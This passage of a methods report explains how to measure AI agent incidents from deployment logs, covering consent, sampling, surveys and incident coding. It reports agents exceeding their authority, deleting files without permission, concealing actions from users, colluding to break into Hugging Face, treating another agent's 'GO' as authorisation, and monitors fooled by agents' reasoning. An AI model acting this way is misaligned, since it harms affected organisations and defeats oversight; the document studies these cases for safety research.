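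Employees have different reasons to refuse than patients do. In the imagined study with 100 incidents in a million runs, suppose employees release 60% of ordinary runs but only 30% of runs with an incident. The researchers would then find 30 incidents in about 600,000 runs, or 5 per 100,000, which is half the true rate. But employees who are frustrated with their agent might be especially willing to share its failures, and then the study would overstate the rate. Even the direction of the bias differs across the medical studies, so researchers can't safely correct for it by assumption.

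### Notice with a chance to opt out

Most of the patients missing in Geneva had not replied. If the hospital had told everyone about the research and removed only those who objected, it would have kept 87% of the patients, assuming the same people had objected. Bosmani and colleagues suggest exploring this approach.

*Ethical issues in implementation research* describes a randomised trial that compared opt-in and opt-out recruitment for a study of angina, for which patients had to attend a clinic. When patients had to opt in, 38% attended, compared with 50% when they had to opt out. The opt-out group was in poorer health, so requiring patients to opt in had apparently lost some of the sicker ones.

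Silence does not count as consent under the GDPR, so an opt-out study needs another legal basis, such as legitimate interest. Some people will also miss the notice and never make a choice. Being told can matter even to people who would agree. In *Let's get the best quality research we can*, a study of British attitudes to research on health data, every participant would have agreed to a review of their medical records if asked. But they were evenly split on researchers using the records without asking, and some thought it was polite to inform patients.

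Notifying employees can also change their behaviour, because those who expect researchers to read their transcripts may supervise their agents more carefully. A study can largely avoid this by using only runs that finished before the notice went out. The EDPB wants people to hear about a new research use before it begins, so the notice can come after the original run. Employees could then have a few weeks to opt out by writing to the researchers rather than their manager. Customers and outside contacts could get an email or, where that is impossible, a public notice.

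### Does posting a transcript count as consent?

Some researchers use material that people have already made public instead of asking for consent. Shaffer Shane and colleagues, who collected transcripts of apparent scheming from X, reasoned that users had shared them to alert others to the behaviour. They removed usernames and used only models that do not retain inputs for training.

That reasoning is fair for a user who posts a warning about their own agent, but much weaker for a customer whose name happens to be in the screenshot. The EDPB makes a similar distinction for sensitive data. Someone who posts about their own health may have made that information public, but a friend who posts it has not done so on their behalf. In one EDPB example, researchers studying young adults' social media use and mental health check that users chose to make their profiles public, replace names with codes,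 notify the users through the platform and let them object. Removing a username gives little protection if the paper quotes the post word for word, since anyone can search for the sentence.

Researchers at the University of Zurich got into serious trouble in 2025 over consent on a public forum, although their study was an intervention rather than an observation. Over four months, they posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, to test how persuasive the comments were. They did not tell the forum's users, and some accounts posed as a rape victim or a trauma counsellor. After the moderators learned of the experiment and complained, the university's ethics commission formally warned the lead researcher. The moderators then made the experiment public, and after the outcry, the team decided not to publish.

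Reading logs involves no such deception, because the researcher sends nothing to anyone. But the Zurich team also had a model infer users' age, gender and politics from their past posts, and falsely told it that the users had given informed consent. The model turned public posts into profiles that were not public. A researcher who linked one programmer's public coding sessions could similarly assemble a history of mistakes that the programmer never chose to publish.

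### What aggregation hides

A third substitute for individual consent is software that reads the transcripts and shows researchers only general patterns. Anthropic has such a tool, which it first called Clio and now calls Anthropic Insights. As Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe it, the tool works in five steps:

1. A model reads each conversation and answers a question about it, such as what task the user is working on, while leaving out private details.
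2. Software turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and puts similar answers into the same group.
3. The tool drops any group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
4. A model reads a sample of the answers in each remaining group and writes a title and a summary, again without private details.
5. A model checks the summaries and removes any group that still reveals something private, including facts about a small organisation such as a 15-person business.

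In spring 2026, three outside groups, including METR, designed their own studies with this tool, according to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026). Each study covered about 250,000 conversations, and the researchers saw only summaries and counts. The researchers may still have had legal duties towards the people in the data. In one of the EDPB's examples, a university decides how a retail company should analyse its customers' purchases for a study. The university is responsible under the GDPR even though it never holds the data.

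The third step harms safety research the most. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) gives no figure for the minimums, but *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) gives a group of fewer than 50 conversations as an example of one the tool would drop. At the imagined rate of 10 incidents per 100,000 runs, a sample of 250,000 runs would contain about 25 incidents. A minimum of 50 would remove them all, even if the software put them all in one group.

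A sample ten times as large would contain about 250 incidents, enough to clear that minimum. But if they all came from two or three customers, the requirement for a minimum number of accounts would still remove them, as it would have in Anthropic's autonomy study. The tool also merges some small groups into larger ones, so a few deleted backups might end up in a harmless-looking group about managing files. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding rare but serious events and cannot prove that a behaviour is absent.

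Anthropic's safety staff work under fewer limits. When they use the tool to look for violations of company policy, they switch off the minimum group sizes and the final check, and they can trace results to individual accounts. Only a small number of authorised staff can see these results. Anthropic can therefore look for rare behaviour that outside researchers using the same tool would miss.

Groups that meet the minimum size are still a poor basis for estimating rates. Anthropic warns that two analyses of the same data will produce different groups, and that a question which forces the model to name a problem in every conversation will make problems look more common than they are. It recommends using fixed categories to estimate rates. Researchers could ask, for example, whether the agent deleted a file without permission, and allow the answers "yes", "no" and "unclear". The total might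 then meet the minimum even if a breakdown by type of company did not. Researchers still could not read the transcripts to check the answers. Anthropic withheld one set of results from the Oxford group because it suspected that a badly worded question had produced misleading descriptions.

The pilot also had consent bias. It excluded Anthropic's business plans and its API, so it covered hardly any of the deployments that this kind of field study is about. METR's coding sessions came only from consumers who had opted in to letting Anthropic use their data to improve its models.

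Researchers have tested the privacy that the public gets in return for these losses. Privacy specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the pilot's published results and failed, although they did link one group to a popular open-source project. Anthropic now plans to raise the minimums substantially, which will hide still more rare behaviour. Using their own copy of the tool and invented patients, Annamalai and colleagues showed that someone who plants conversations in the data can sometimes make the summaries reveal another user's medical history. Anthropic considers this attack impractical against the real system because an attacker would not know in advance when a study will draw its sample. Annamalai and colleagues disagree because outside researchers and their acquaintances might know more about a study than Anthropic assumes.

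Studying rare incidents probably requires a different arrangement. Software could pick out the few transcripts that look relevant, and a small team could then read those in full in a secure environment, under ethical supervision and with names replaced by codes. This is more intrusive for the people in those transcripts, but it affects far fewer people than having researchers read every transcript.

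### When the logs show serious harm

Researchers who read full transcripts may find a problem that needs action before publication, such as an agent that is still sending customers' records to the wrong address. The Tuskegee study is a warning too, because its doctors kept observing men with syphilis without treating them after penicillin had become the standard treatment.

But confidentiality can also protect participants. The EDPB gives the example of researchers who interview possible victims of domestic violence under a legal duty of secrecy. The researchers may not pass on data about the alleged abusers, even to the police, and they explain this before the interview. Without that protection, speaking to the researchers could put a victim in danger.

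In a study of company logs, the first step after finding a harm is usually easier. Researchers can tell the company, which already has the records and can stop the agent, without breaking any promise to it. The decision is harder when the company does nothing, or when people outside it are in danger and do not know. Before seeing any data, researchers should therefore agree in the contract which harms require a warning, who receives it, how quickly, and when the researchers may go to a regulator.

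Researchers who find a leak in progress should warn the company's security staff the same day. Under the GDPR, a company that becomes aware of a leak of personal data generally has 72 hours to notify the regulator, and it must also tell the people affected if the risk to them is high. If the fault lies in the model or the agent product, other companies may be exposed, so the contract should let researchers describe the problem to the provider without naming the deployer. Ninety days, the time security researchers often give a company to fix a flaw before they publish it, is far too long to stay silent about an ongoing leak.

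The contract should also bar researchers from reporting employees' minor lapses to management. If researchers reported every careless approval, the study would become workplace surveillance, and employees would be right to refuse to take part. The notice or consent form can explain what the researchers will report, for instance an immediate danger to other people but not a breach of company policy.

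Somebody also has to look at the data soon enough to act on it. In many clinical trials, an independent committee reviews results as they come in and can recommend stopping the trial. A log study could have one person check new transcripts for continuing harm while the main analysis waits. If the researchers warn the company, it will presumably fix the fault, which changes the deployment. The incident still belongs in the results, but the researchers should record the date of the warning and analyse later runs separately.

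Researchers who see only aggregates can do very little about the harm they find, because they do not know whose agent caused it. In the 2026 pilot, Anthropic passed aggregate data about policy violations to its own Safeguards team. Under such an arrangement, only the provider can find out who is in danger and decide whether to warn them.

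## Choosing which companies, agents and actions to observe

A sampling frame is a list from which researchers can draw a random sample, giving everything on the list a known chance of selection. Governments keep registers of companies, but nobody keeps a register of the AI agents inside them, and companies often can't list their own agents either. The Cloud Security Alliance's *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments* (2026) reports a survey of 418 IT and security professionals. Of these, 68% were highly confident that they could see their organisation's agents, yet 82% had discovered agents they didn't know about in the past year, and half of that 82% had done so more than once.

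Researchers can sample in two stages, first drawing companies at random from a business register and then listing the agents inside each company that agrees to take part. Starting from a security vendor's client list would be cheaper, but companies that pay for agent monitoring probably differ from the rest. They may be more careful or have bought the software after a bad experience.

A security team's list of its company's agents is only a start, because network traffic to model providers, cloud bills and expense claims will reveal others. Two incomplete lists can be used to estimate how many agents both have missed, by a method that ecologists use to count fish. Suppose the security team lists 60 agents, network traffic reveals 50, and 30 appear on both lists. The traffic revealed half of the security team's agents. If it revealed half of all agents, there are 100 in total (60 × 50 / 30),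 and 20 are on neither list. The method assumes that being on one list does not make an agent more likely to be on the other. Official, well-run agents are probably more likely to appear on both, in which case the true total is above 100.

Researchers must also decide what qualifies as one deployment before they count deployments. The same coding agent on 300 laptops could be one deployment, or 300 if each programmer sets different permissions.

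### Companies, deployments, runs and tool calls

Researchers can sample companies, deployments, runs or tool calls, and the level they choose can change the answer completely.

Suppose that 90 deployments make 10 tool calls each in a week and another 10 make 1,000 each. The busy 10% make 10,000 of the 10,900 calls, or 92%. If a human approves actions only in the busy deployments, researchers who sample calls will find human approval for 92% of them, while researchers who sample deployments will find it in 10%. Both figures are correct, but a provider that wants to know how much of its traffic a human checks needs the 92%, and an insurer that wants to know how many customers have no checks needs the 10%.

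Researchers can convert one figure into the other if they know each unit's chance of selection. Say they draw one call in ten at random, which gives them about 90 calls from quiet deployments and 1,000 from busy ones. To estimate shares of deployments, they weight each call by the inverse of its deployment's number of calls. The 90 calls count for 1/10 each, or 9 in total, and the 1,000 calls count for 1/1,000 each, or 1 in total. The weighted sample is 90% quiet deployments and 10% busy ones, which matches their true shares. Researchers also need to weight runs by their chance of selection when they take 500 from every company. If one company has 100,000 runs a month and another has 5,000, each sampled run represents 200 runs at the first company and 10 at the second.

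Weighting makes the estimate less precise, because 90 of the 1,090 calls now carry 90% of the weight. It also requires the number of calls per deployment, which researchers may not have. A provider knows which customer sent a call, but a customer may run several agents, and the provider can't always tell them apart.

Weighting cannot account for companies that had no chance of selection, such as those that run open-weight models on their own machines and are absent from every provider's data. Companies that volunteer pose a similar problem because nobody knows how likely each was to come forward. Researchers can weight volunteers to match the known mix of industries and company sizes, which helps if a bank that volunteers resembles a bank of the same size that doesn't. If the banks with the weakest supervision stay away, the weighted estimate will still be too low.

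### Anthropic's study of a million tool calls

Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy observed both individual API calls and whole runs. Its random sample of 998,481 API calls covers thousands of customers, but its whole runs come from Claude Code, a single product that people use overwhelmingly for software engineering.

On the API, a Claude model scored each call's risk and autonomy from 1 to 10 based on its context, including the customer's instructions and the conversation so far. Anthropic then averaged the scores within groups of similar actions. Most actions were low-risk. Actions in one group, which retrieved patients' medical records, averaged 4.4 for risk and 3.2 for autonomy. Those in another, which planted disguised backdoors to steal access keys, averaged 6.0 and 8.0, but Anthropic suspects that many such cases were security tests.

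About 80% of calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or human approval. The model detected human involvement in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that step-by-step approval becomes impractical as the number of steps grows.

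Only 0.8% of calls appeared to be irreversible, such as an email to a customer, but the share of runs with an irreversible action could be much higher. If runs average 50 calls, as in the imagined study, and irreversible calls are scattered among them at random, about a third of runs contain at least one (1 − 0.992^50). If each affected run contains exactly one, the share is 40%. If the irreversible calls all fall in a few runs that only send emails, the share could be as low as 0.8%. The API data can't show which of these is closest to the truth.

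Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls, but Anthropic warns that its sample overrepresents deployments that make many calls, including coding agents that edit files repeatedly. If each coding deployment made ten times as many calls as any other, coding would account for only about 9% of deployments. By contrast, chance error in the share of calls is only a fraction of a percentage point.

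Claude Code let Anthropic measure how long the agent worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The typical stretch lasted about 45 seconds and changed little over several months. The 99.9th percentile, which only one stretch in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. The rise was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic thinks better models were not the only cause. Users may also have been learning to trust the agent or giving it more ambitious tasks.

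After mid-January the longest stretches became somewhat shorter. Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February, so one possible reason is that the new users had different work or habits. In that case, the figure for all users could have fallen even if the agent worked just as long as before for every existing user. Researchers can check for this by following the same group of users over time.

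Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. Anthropic's explanation is that users who approve each action have little need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

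That is plausible, but the people with 750 sessions were unusual. The data covered only people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so to reach 750 sessions before Anthropic published in February, they must have averaged about five a day. People who distrusted the agent may have given up long before. Anthropic also notes that manual approval was the default, so some of the change may reflect users adjusting a setting. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, most plans now start in a mode where a classifier checks each action instead of the user. A repeat of the study would probably find more automatic approval for that reason alone.

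The agent also limited its own autonomy. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. About a third of its stops were to offer a choice between approaches, and 11% were to get approval before acting. These figures don't show that it stopped at the right moments, and Anthropic acknowledges that some questions may have been unnecessary.

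The study also covered only one provider's models over a few months. Privacy rules prevented staff from checking Claude's judgements against the underlying data, although they validated the judgements on internal data where possible. The study is good evidence about what Claude was doing in early 2026, but much weaker evidence about how many companies let agents work unsupervised, because it counted actions rather than companies.

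### Asking the people who build agents

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026), the largest academic study of deployed agents, used the deployment as its unit of analysis. It surveyed 306 people who build agents and interviewed 20 teams between April and November 2025. It based its main results on the 86 survey responses that described a system in production or a pilot. The interviews covered 14 systems in production and 6 pilots.

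In the survey, 68% of these agents took at most ten steps before a human intervened, and 74% of teams relied mainly on people to evaluate the results. More than nine in ten agents served human users rather than other software, and about half of the agents were for the company's own employees. In interviews, teams reported deploying internally first because mistakes there did less harm and more people could catch them. Keeping agents reliable was the hardest part of development.

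Pan and colleagues set out to study successful deployments, and their recruitment suited that aim. For the interviews, they started with teams from their professional network at large technology companies and expanded from there through snowball sampling. They advertised the survey at a Berkeley summit on agents, a meetup, an online course and on social media. A team that had already shut down its agent after a failure, such as deleting a customer database, would have had no deployed system to describe. The study therefore can't show whether tight limits help agents stay in use, because the agents that failed may have had the same limits.

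Studying only deployments that are still running introduces survivorship bias. This is a particular problem for safety researchers because incidents are one reason companies shut agents down. A study can reduce the bias by listing deployments at the start of a period and following all of them to the end, including those that close.

The samples are also small. Every survey question was optional, and only 53 respondents with deployed systems said how long users would wait for an answer. Even if all 86 had answered the question about steps, sampling error alone would give the 68% figure a range of about 58% to 78%. Pan and colleagues ask readers to treat their results as qualitative evidence rather than fixed estimates of prevalence. The results are particularly useful for explaining why teams keep agents simple, which researchers can't learn from a provider's logs.

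Finance was one of the leading fields in this survey, at 44% of deployed systems, although a system could belong to several fields. In Anthropic's data, no field other than software engineering exceeded a few percent of calls. The two studies have different samples, but their findings may be compatible because the survey counts systems and Anthropic counts calls. A bank's agent that prepares ten reports a day and a coding agent that makes thousands of calls each count as one deployed system.

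### Why company surveys disagree

Surveys by security and software vendors use the company as their unit of analysis, and in 2026 several found that agents often exceed their authority. The Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026) reported that this had happened at 53% of organisations. TechInformed reported a figure of 65% from Enterprise Management Associates (EMA), a research and consulting firm. The News International's *Over half of UK firms say an AI agent went rogue* (2026) reported that a Harris Poll of chief information officers found 31% overall and 53% in Britain.

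| Source | What the headline figure counts | Respondents | Sponsor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud Security Alliance | Agents exceed their intended permissions "occasionally or sometimes": 53% | 445 IT and security professionals | Zenity |
| TechInformed on EMA | An agent acted outside its intended scope or authorised access, including near misses: 65% | 202 IT and security decision-makers at organisations with at least 1,000 employees | Cequence Security |
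| The News International on Harris Poll | An agent broke company policy in a way that affected the business or its customers: 31% | 685 chief information officers in eight countries | Dataiku |

Much of the disagreement between EMA's 65% and the Harris Poll's 31% comes from the wording. EMA's figure combines 29% who reported a measurable impact with 36% who reported a near miss that someone caught. The 29% is close to the Harris Poll's 31%, for which respondents also had to report some effect on the business or its customers. The surveys differ in respondents and countries, so the match may be partly luck.

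The answers to one survey question can also be summarised in conflicting ways. In the Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Agent Security Starts with Scope Control* (2026), only 8% of respondents said that agents never exceed their permissions, 53% answered "occasionally or sometimes", and 39% gave neither answer. The chief executive of Zenity, the sponsor, described violations as routine at nine in ten organisations. That figure apparently counts everyone who did not answer "never", so it includes the 53% whose answer does not suggest that violations are routine.

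Changing the wording between surveys can create a false trend. Gravitee (2026), which sells software for managing agents, reported that 88% of firms had "experienced or suspected" a security or privacy incident involving an agent in the past year. In November, a new Gravitee survey found that 52% had experienced one (DIGIT's *Half of Firms Report AI Agent Security Incidents* (2026)). Dropping the word "suspected" is a more likely explanation for the lower figure than a real fall in incidents, because the share of organisations with more than 150 agents had more than doubled since April, and the share whose leaders felt very prepared for an incident had fallen from 47% to 29%.

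Surveys in the same country can diverge just as much. The Harris Poll's figure for Britain in September was 53%. A month later, Kelly (2026), in *88% of UK firms have had an "agentic security incident"*, reported the higher figure from a poll of cybersecurity leaders by the software company ServiceNow. The two polls may have counted different things, since British companies' agents probably did not become that much worse in a month. A security leader may count a blocked attack as an incident, while a chief information officer asked about harm to customers would not.

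The highest figure came from a survey described in Economist Enterprise's *AI agents are breaking things and organisations know it* (2026), in which 98% of 804 business decision-makers reported a "disruptive agent-related incident". Rubrik, which sells tools for monitoring agents and undoing their mistakes, supported the survey. Everyone in the sample worked at an organisation with at least $500 million in annual revenue and agents already in operation. EMA's sample also included companies that were only evaluating agents, according to Cequence Security's *New Cequence & EMA Research*, so some of them may have had no agents in operation that could misbehave.

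Size matters because a company that runs more agents is more likely to have at least one incident. If 1 run in 10,000 goes wrong, a company with 1,000 runs a year has about a 10% chance of an incident that year, while one with 50,000 runs has a 99% chance, although its agents are no worse. As companies give agents more work, the share with an incident will tend to rise even if each run becomes somewhat safer.

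The sponsors all sell products in this area, which gives them a reason to prefer broad definitions and large headline numbers, though it does not make the survey answers false. Zenity, for example, paid for the Cloud Security Alliance's survey and helped write the questions, but the Alliance's own analysts interpreted the answers.

The surveys are also biased in the other direction, because companies can report only what they noticed. In EMA's survey, 46% could not easily produce a complete record of one agent's actions over the previous 30 days. *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) adds that seven of the 202 organisations most often learned of out-of-scope actions from a customer or partner. These surveys are therefore reasonable evidence that many companies have caught agents exceeding their authority, but they can't show how often this happens per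 run.

### What it means to find no incidents

Researchers who read transcripts may read for months and find no incidents. Suppose they read 500 random runs from each of 20 companies of equal size, would recognise any incident they saw, and find none. If runs are independent, the 3/*n* rule of thumb gives an upper limit of 3 incidents per 10,000 runs. If the companies together complete a million runs a month, that rate would still mean 300 incidents a month.

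Statisticians call this the rule of three. The 3 comes from finding the rate *p* at which a sample of *n* runs would contain no incidents only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

For small *p*, the solution is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

But runs in one company share permissions, instructions and supervisors, so they tend to go wrong together. Statisticians describe this with the within-company correlation, ρ, which is 0 if runs from the same company are no more alike than runs from different companies, and 1 if they all have the same outcome. With *m* runs from each company, the design effect is

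1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

and dividing the sample size by it gives the number of independent runs that would be equally informative. If ρ is 0.01, the design effect is 1 + 499 × 0.01, or about 6. The 10,000 runs are then worth about 1,670 independent ones, and the upper limit weakens to roughly 1 in 560. That would be almost 1,800 incidents a month.

When events are rare, even a correlation of 0.01 means they are extremely clustered. Suppose that one company in a hundred averages one incident per 100 runs and the other 99 have none. The overall rate is still 1 in 10,000, and ρ is about 0.01. A random sample of 20 companies has an 82% chance (0.99^20) of missing the companies with incidents, and researchers would then find none however many runs they read.

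Adding companies therefore improves the limit much more than reading more runs from each one. If the researchers read 50,000 runs from each of the same 20 companies, a hundred times as many as before, the limit improves only from 1 in 560 to 1 in 665. If they instead read 100 runs from each of 100 companies, the same total as before, it improves to about 1 in 1,700. Recruiting 80 more companies may be far harder than reading the logs, so some studies will have to accept the weaker limit.

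A sample without incidents contains no information about how strongly incidents cluster, so researchers have to take ρ from an earlier study or show results for several values. With ρ at 0.001, the limit for the original sample is about 1 in 2,200, and at 0.05 it is about 1 in 130. These limits also assume that the companies were chosen at random. If the twenty were volunteers, the limits apply at most to companies like them.

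### Reading more of the risky runs

Researchers can find more incidents with the same amount of reading if they know which runs are more likely to contain them. In stratified sampling, they divide runs into groups, or strata, and choose how many to read from each. They might divide runs by whether the agent deleted files, changed permissions or sent messages outside the company, since logs usually record these actions.

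In the earlier example of a million runs a month with 100 incidents, 20,000 of the runs might be risky in this sense and contain 80 of the incidents. If the researchers can read 10,000 runs, a simple random sample would include about 200 risky ones. The table compares this sample with two that include more risky runs, and it ignores clustering. To estimate the total number of incidents, the researchers weight each run by the inverse of its chance of selection.

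| Risky runs read | Ordinary runs read | Incidents they should expect to find | Typical error in the estimated total of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 9,800 | 1 | about 100 |
| 2,200 | 7,800 | 9 | about 56 |
| 8,000 | 2,000 | 32 | about 100 |

The third sample is by far the best for learning how incidents happen, because it should provide 32 of them to study. But it is no better than a simple random sample for estimating the total number of incidents, because each of its 2,000 ordinary runs represents 490 others. Usually none of those 2,000 runs contains an incident, so the estimate leaves out all 20 incidents among ordinary runs. About 4% of the time, one of them does, which adds 490 to the estimate.

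The second sample is close to the best possible for estimating the total. It follows Jerzy Neyman's 1934 rule, which makes the number of runs read from each stratum proportional to *N*√(*p*(1 − *p*)), where *N* is the stratum's size and *p* its incident rate. Ordinary runs have a low rate, but there are so many of them that they still make up most of the sample. Researchers don't know the rates in advance, so they need to estimate them with a small pilot or a cautious guess.

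Whatever their goal, researchers should keep reading some ordinary runs, because they may be wrong about which runs are risky. A request to tidy a folder looks harmless, so researchers who sorted runs by the user's request would probably have classed the deleted backup as ordinary. Sorting by the agent's actions would have caught that deletion, but it could miss an agent that copies a password into a report. Researchers should also store each run's chance of selection with the data. Otherwise, someone who later counts 32 incidents in 10,000 runs could report a rate 32 times too high.

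## Deciding from the logs whether an incident happened

When the software company's agent deletes a backup of credentials while tidying a folder, the transcript may contain only the request, a few file listings, three deletions and a short report that the folder is now clean. Nothing in the transcript marks the run as an incident. Whether the researchers count it as one depends on how they define an incident, how they search the logs, and who checks the results.

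### From transcript to coded incident

Researchers should write the case definition before they read the logs, or they will be tempted to fit it to whatever they find. The definition might cover any run in which an agent changed, deleted or disclosed something in a live system without permission. A run in which an agent deleted a backup would then count, even if the agent took the file for rubbish. If the definition required the agent to know that it was overstepping, the run would count only if the transcript showed that the agent had recognised the file as a backup.

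Epidemiologists also grade how certain they are of each case. In an outbreak, they may classify a patient with symptoms of the disease as a probable case, then as a confirmed case after a positive laboratory test. The transcript alone might be enough to classify the deleted backup as a probable incident, and the company could confirm it by checking that nobody had approved the deletion.

The definition must also specify what counts as one incident. In July 2026, agents taking a hacking test at OpenAI began communicating without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 700 agents joined the attack, so a study could record one incident or 700 runs with an incident. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents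 in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) counts six runs as three incidents, because agents broke into the same organisation in four of the runs. A study would use the six runs to calculate a rate per run and the three incidents to count the organisations harmed.

Next, the researchers need a search fast enough to run on a million transcripts, such as one that finds every run with a delete command. A language model then reads those runs and answers fixed questions, such as whether any instruction covered the deleted file, and people read the runs that the model flags. Each step can miss the lost backup. For example, the search can miss it if the agent overwrote the file instead of deleting it, and the model can fail to flag it if it interprets "tidy up" as covering everything in the folder.

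Two reviewers should judge each flagged run without seeing each other's answers. The percentage of runs they agree on can be misleading when few flagged runs are real incidents. If each reviewer called a random 7% of the runs incidents without reading any of them, they would still agree on about 87%. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for chance agreement. Two reviewers who each find incidents in 7% of runs and agree on 90% of runs have a kappa of only 0.23, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

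The last step is to grade severity, and companies and safety researchers may want different things from a grade. OECD's *Meta AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident* (2026) describes an agent at Meta that gave wrong advice and acted without approval, which exposed company and user data to employees. Meta graded the incident "Sev 1" on its own scale. A company's grade helps it decide how urgently to respond, but doesn't necessarily reflect how far the agent knowingly overstepped. A study should grade harm and behaviour separately, because a careless agent can destroy a database and a deceptive one may be stopped before it does any damage.

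### METR's scales for overreach and deception

METR's catalogue covers 44 incidents in which an agent took steps that were clearly against the user's intention. METR scores the agent's behaviour in each incident on two scales. Overreach is how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope, and deception is what it did to avoid detection or conceal its actions. Each scale has four tiers, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. The tiers range from staying within the bounds of the task, through subverting routine security or monitoring, to resisting an active human investigation or an attempt to shut the agent down.

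If the software company's agent mistook the backup for rubbish, the deletion probably would not belong in this catalogue. An agent that noticed the credentials, deleted them anyway and reported removing only temporary files would score on both scales.

Of the 44 incidents, 25 involved both overreach and deception, and in 5 the agent took active steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled monitors or erased evidence, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all the incidents. This conclusion offers limited reassurance, because the catalogue could include only incidents that somebody had caught. METR acknowledges that companies may have missed or not reported much more severe incidents.

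The catalogue also can't show how often overreaching agents deceive their users, because METR and the developers selected the cases. METR found more than 100 solutions it judged to be cheating in its own tests, but included only the 18 incidents that seemed most interesting after a quick review, which probably favored deceptive cases over clumsy ones. Another 13 incidents come from the system card for a single model, Claude Mythos Preview, and that number may partly reflect how much Anthropic chose to write about it.

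METR used Claude Opus 4.7 to place each incident within its tier, although seven of the incidents involved Opus 4.7 itself. Having a model from another developer grade the incidents as well would be an easy way to check for leniency.

### Permission, intent and tests that look like work

Permission is hard to code because much of it never appears in the transcript. A manager may have approved a deletion in a meeting, or a company policy that the agent's instructions don't mention may forbid it. A transcript can also contain something that only looks like permission. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and continued.

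An AI system that codes transcripts can also mistake other agents' approval for permission. Wijk and colleagues had one review an agent that had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under a harmless-looking description. It suggested that an earlier analysis might have overstated the problem, partly because the agent had approval from the message board, where the approval came from other agents. A coding rule therefore has to specify who can give permission. Researchers should also ask the deployer for its record of approvals.

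A model's intent is even harder to establish from logs. Anthropic said in its July report that its models had attacked real organisations because they believed the targets were part of a simulated exercise. It based this on the models' written reasoning. In its later assessment, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on Claude's statements.

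It tested the explanation by rerunning the models from points in the original transcripts with the evidence edited. Claude Mythos 5 behaved much as before when the edits made it clearer that the internet was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of Mythos 5 that saw individual results without the preceding context were much more likely to recognise them as real.

Rerunning also changed the interpretation of a more encouraging case. An internal research model had stopped its attack after identifying the target as real, and in July Anthropic cautiously took this as a possible sign that newer models behave better. In most reruns, however, the model kept attacking. A single transcript records only one of many ways an agent might have acted, so it is weak evidence of how the agent usually behaves.

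Researchers who have only a company's logs usually can't run such experiments. They can still code what the logs show, such as whether the instructions stated a limit, whether the agent mentioned it before acting, and whether its final report left the action out. These facts are useful even if nobody can establish what the agent intended.

Anthropic's cases also show how a real attack can look like a test. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, and the models' reasoning often repeated this, but a configuration mistake had left internet access on. Anthropic later tried new monitors that read the models' reasoning, but they missed the Mythos 5 incident because they relied on the reasoning's claims that nothing was real. The opposite error is also easy to make, because the transcript of a security exercise can look like a serious incident at work.

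Researchers can settle many of these cases by checking the deployer's test schedule and its network records, which show which machines the agent reached. They can mark the rest as unclear and report the incident count with and without them.

### Why most flagged runs are harmless

In the imagined study, 100 of a million runs contain an incident. Suppose the detector has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99.9%. It would then flag 80 of the 100 runs with incidents, but it would also wrongly flag 0.1% of the 999,900 harmless runs, or about 1,000.

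| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless | 1,000 | 998,900 | 999,900 |
| Total | 1,080 | 998,920 | 1,000,000 |

The detector flags about 1,080 runs, and only 7% of them are real incidents. A company that reported every flag as an incident would overstate its rate almost elevenfold. False flags can also distort comparisons between companies. If another company's agents routinely delete files, the detector's specificity there might be only 99.8%. With the same true rate of incidents, that company would have about 208 flags per 100,000 runs instead of 108.

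In 1978, Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction for this problem, which epidemiologists use when a medical test makes errors. The share of runs that the detector flags is the sum of its correct flags and its false alarms:

flagged share = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives the Rogan-Gladen estimate:

true rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

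With 1,080 flags in a million runs, the estimated incident rate is (0.00108 + 0.999 − 1) / (0.8 + 0.999 − 1), or 0.0001, which gives the correct figure of 100 incidents.

The correction works only if researchers know the specificity very precisely. If they assume it is 99.95% when it is actually 99.9%, they expect about 500 false alarms instead of 1,000 and mistake the other 500 for correct detections. The estimate rises to about 725 incidents, more than seven times the true number. If they assume 99.89%, the estimate is about minus 25.

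Testing the detector on a modest number of harmless runs will not solve this. Researchers should expect ten false alarms in 10,000 such runs, give or take about three. If the true number of incidents is 100, that uncertainty alone gives the estimate a typical error of about 400. To reduce the error to 20, they would need about four million runs already known to be harmless, which is more than the whole study contains.

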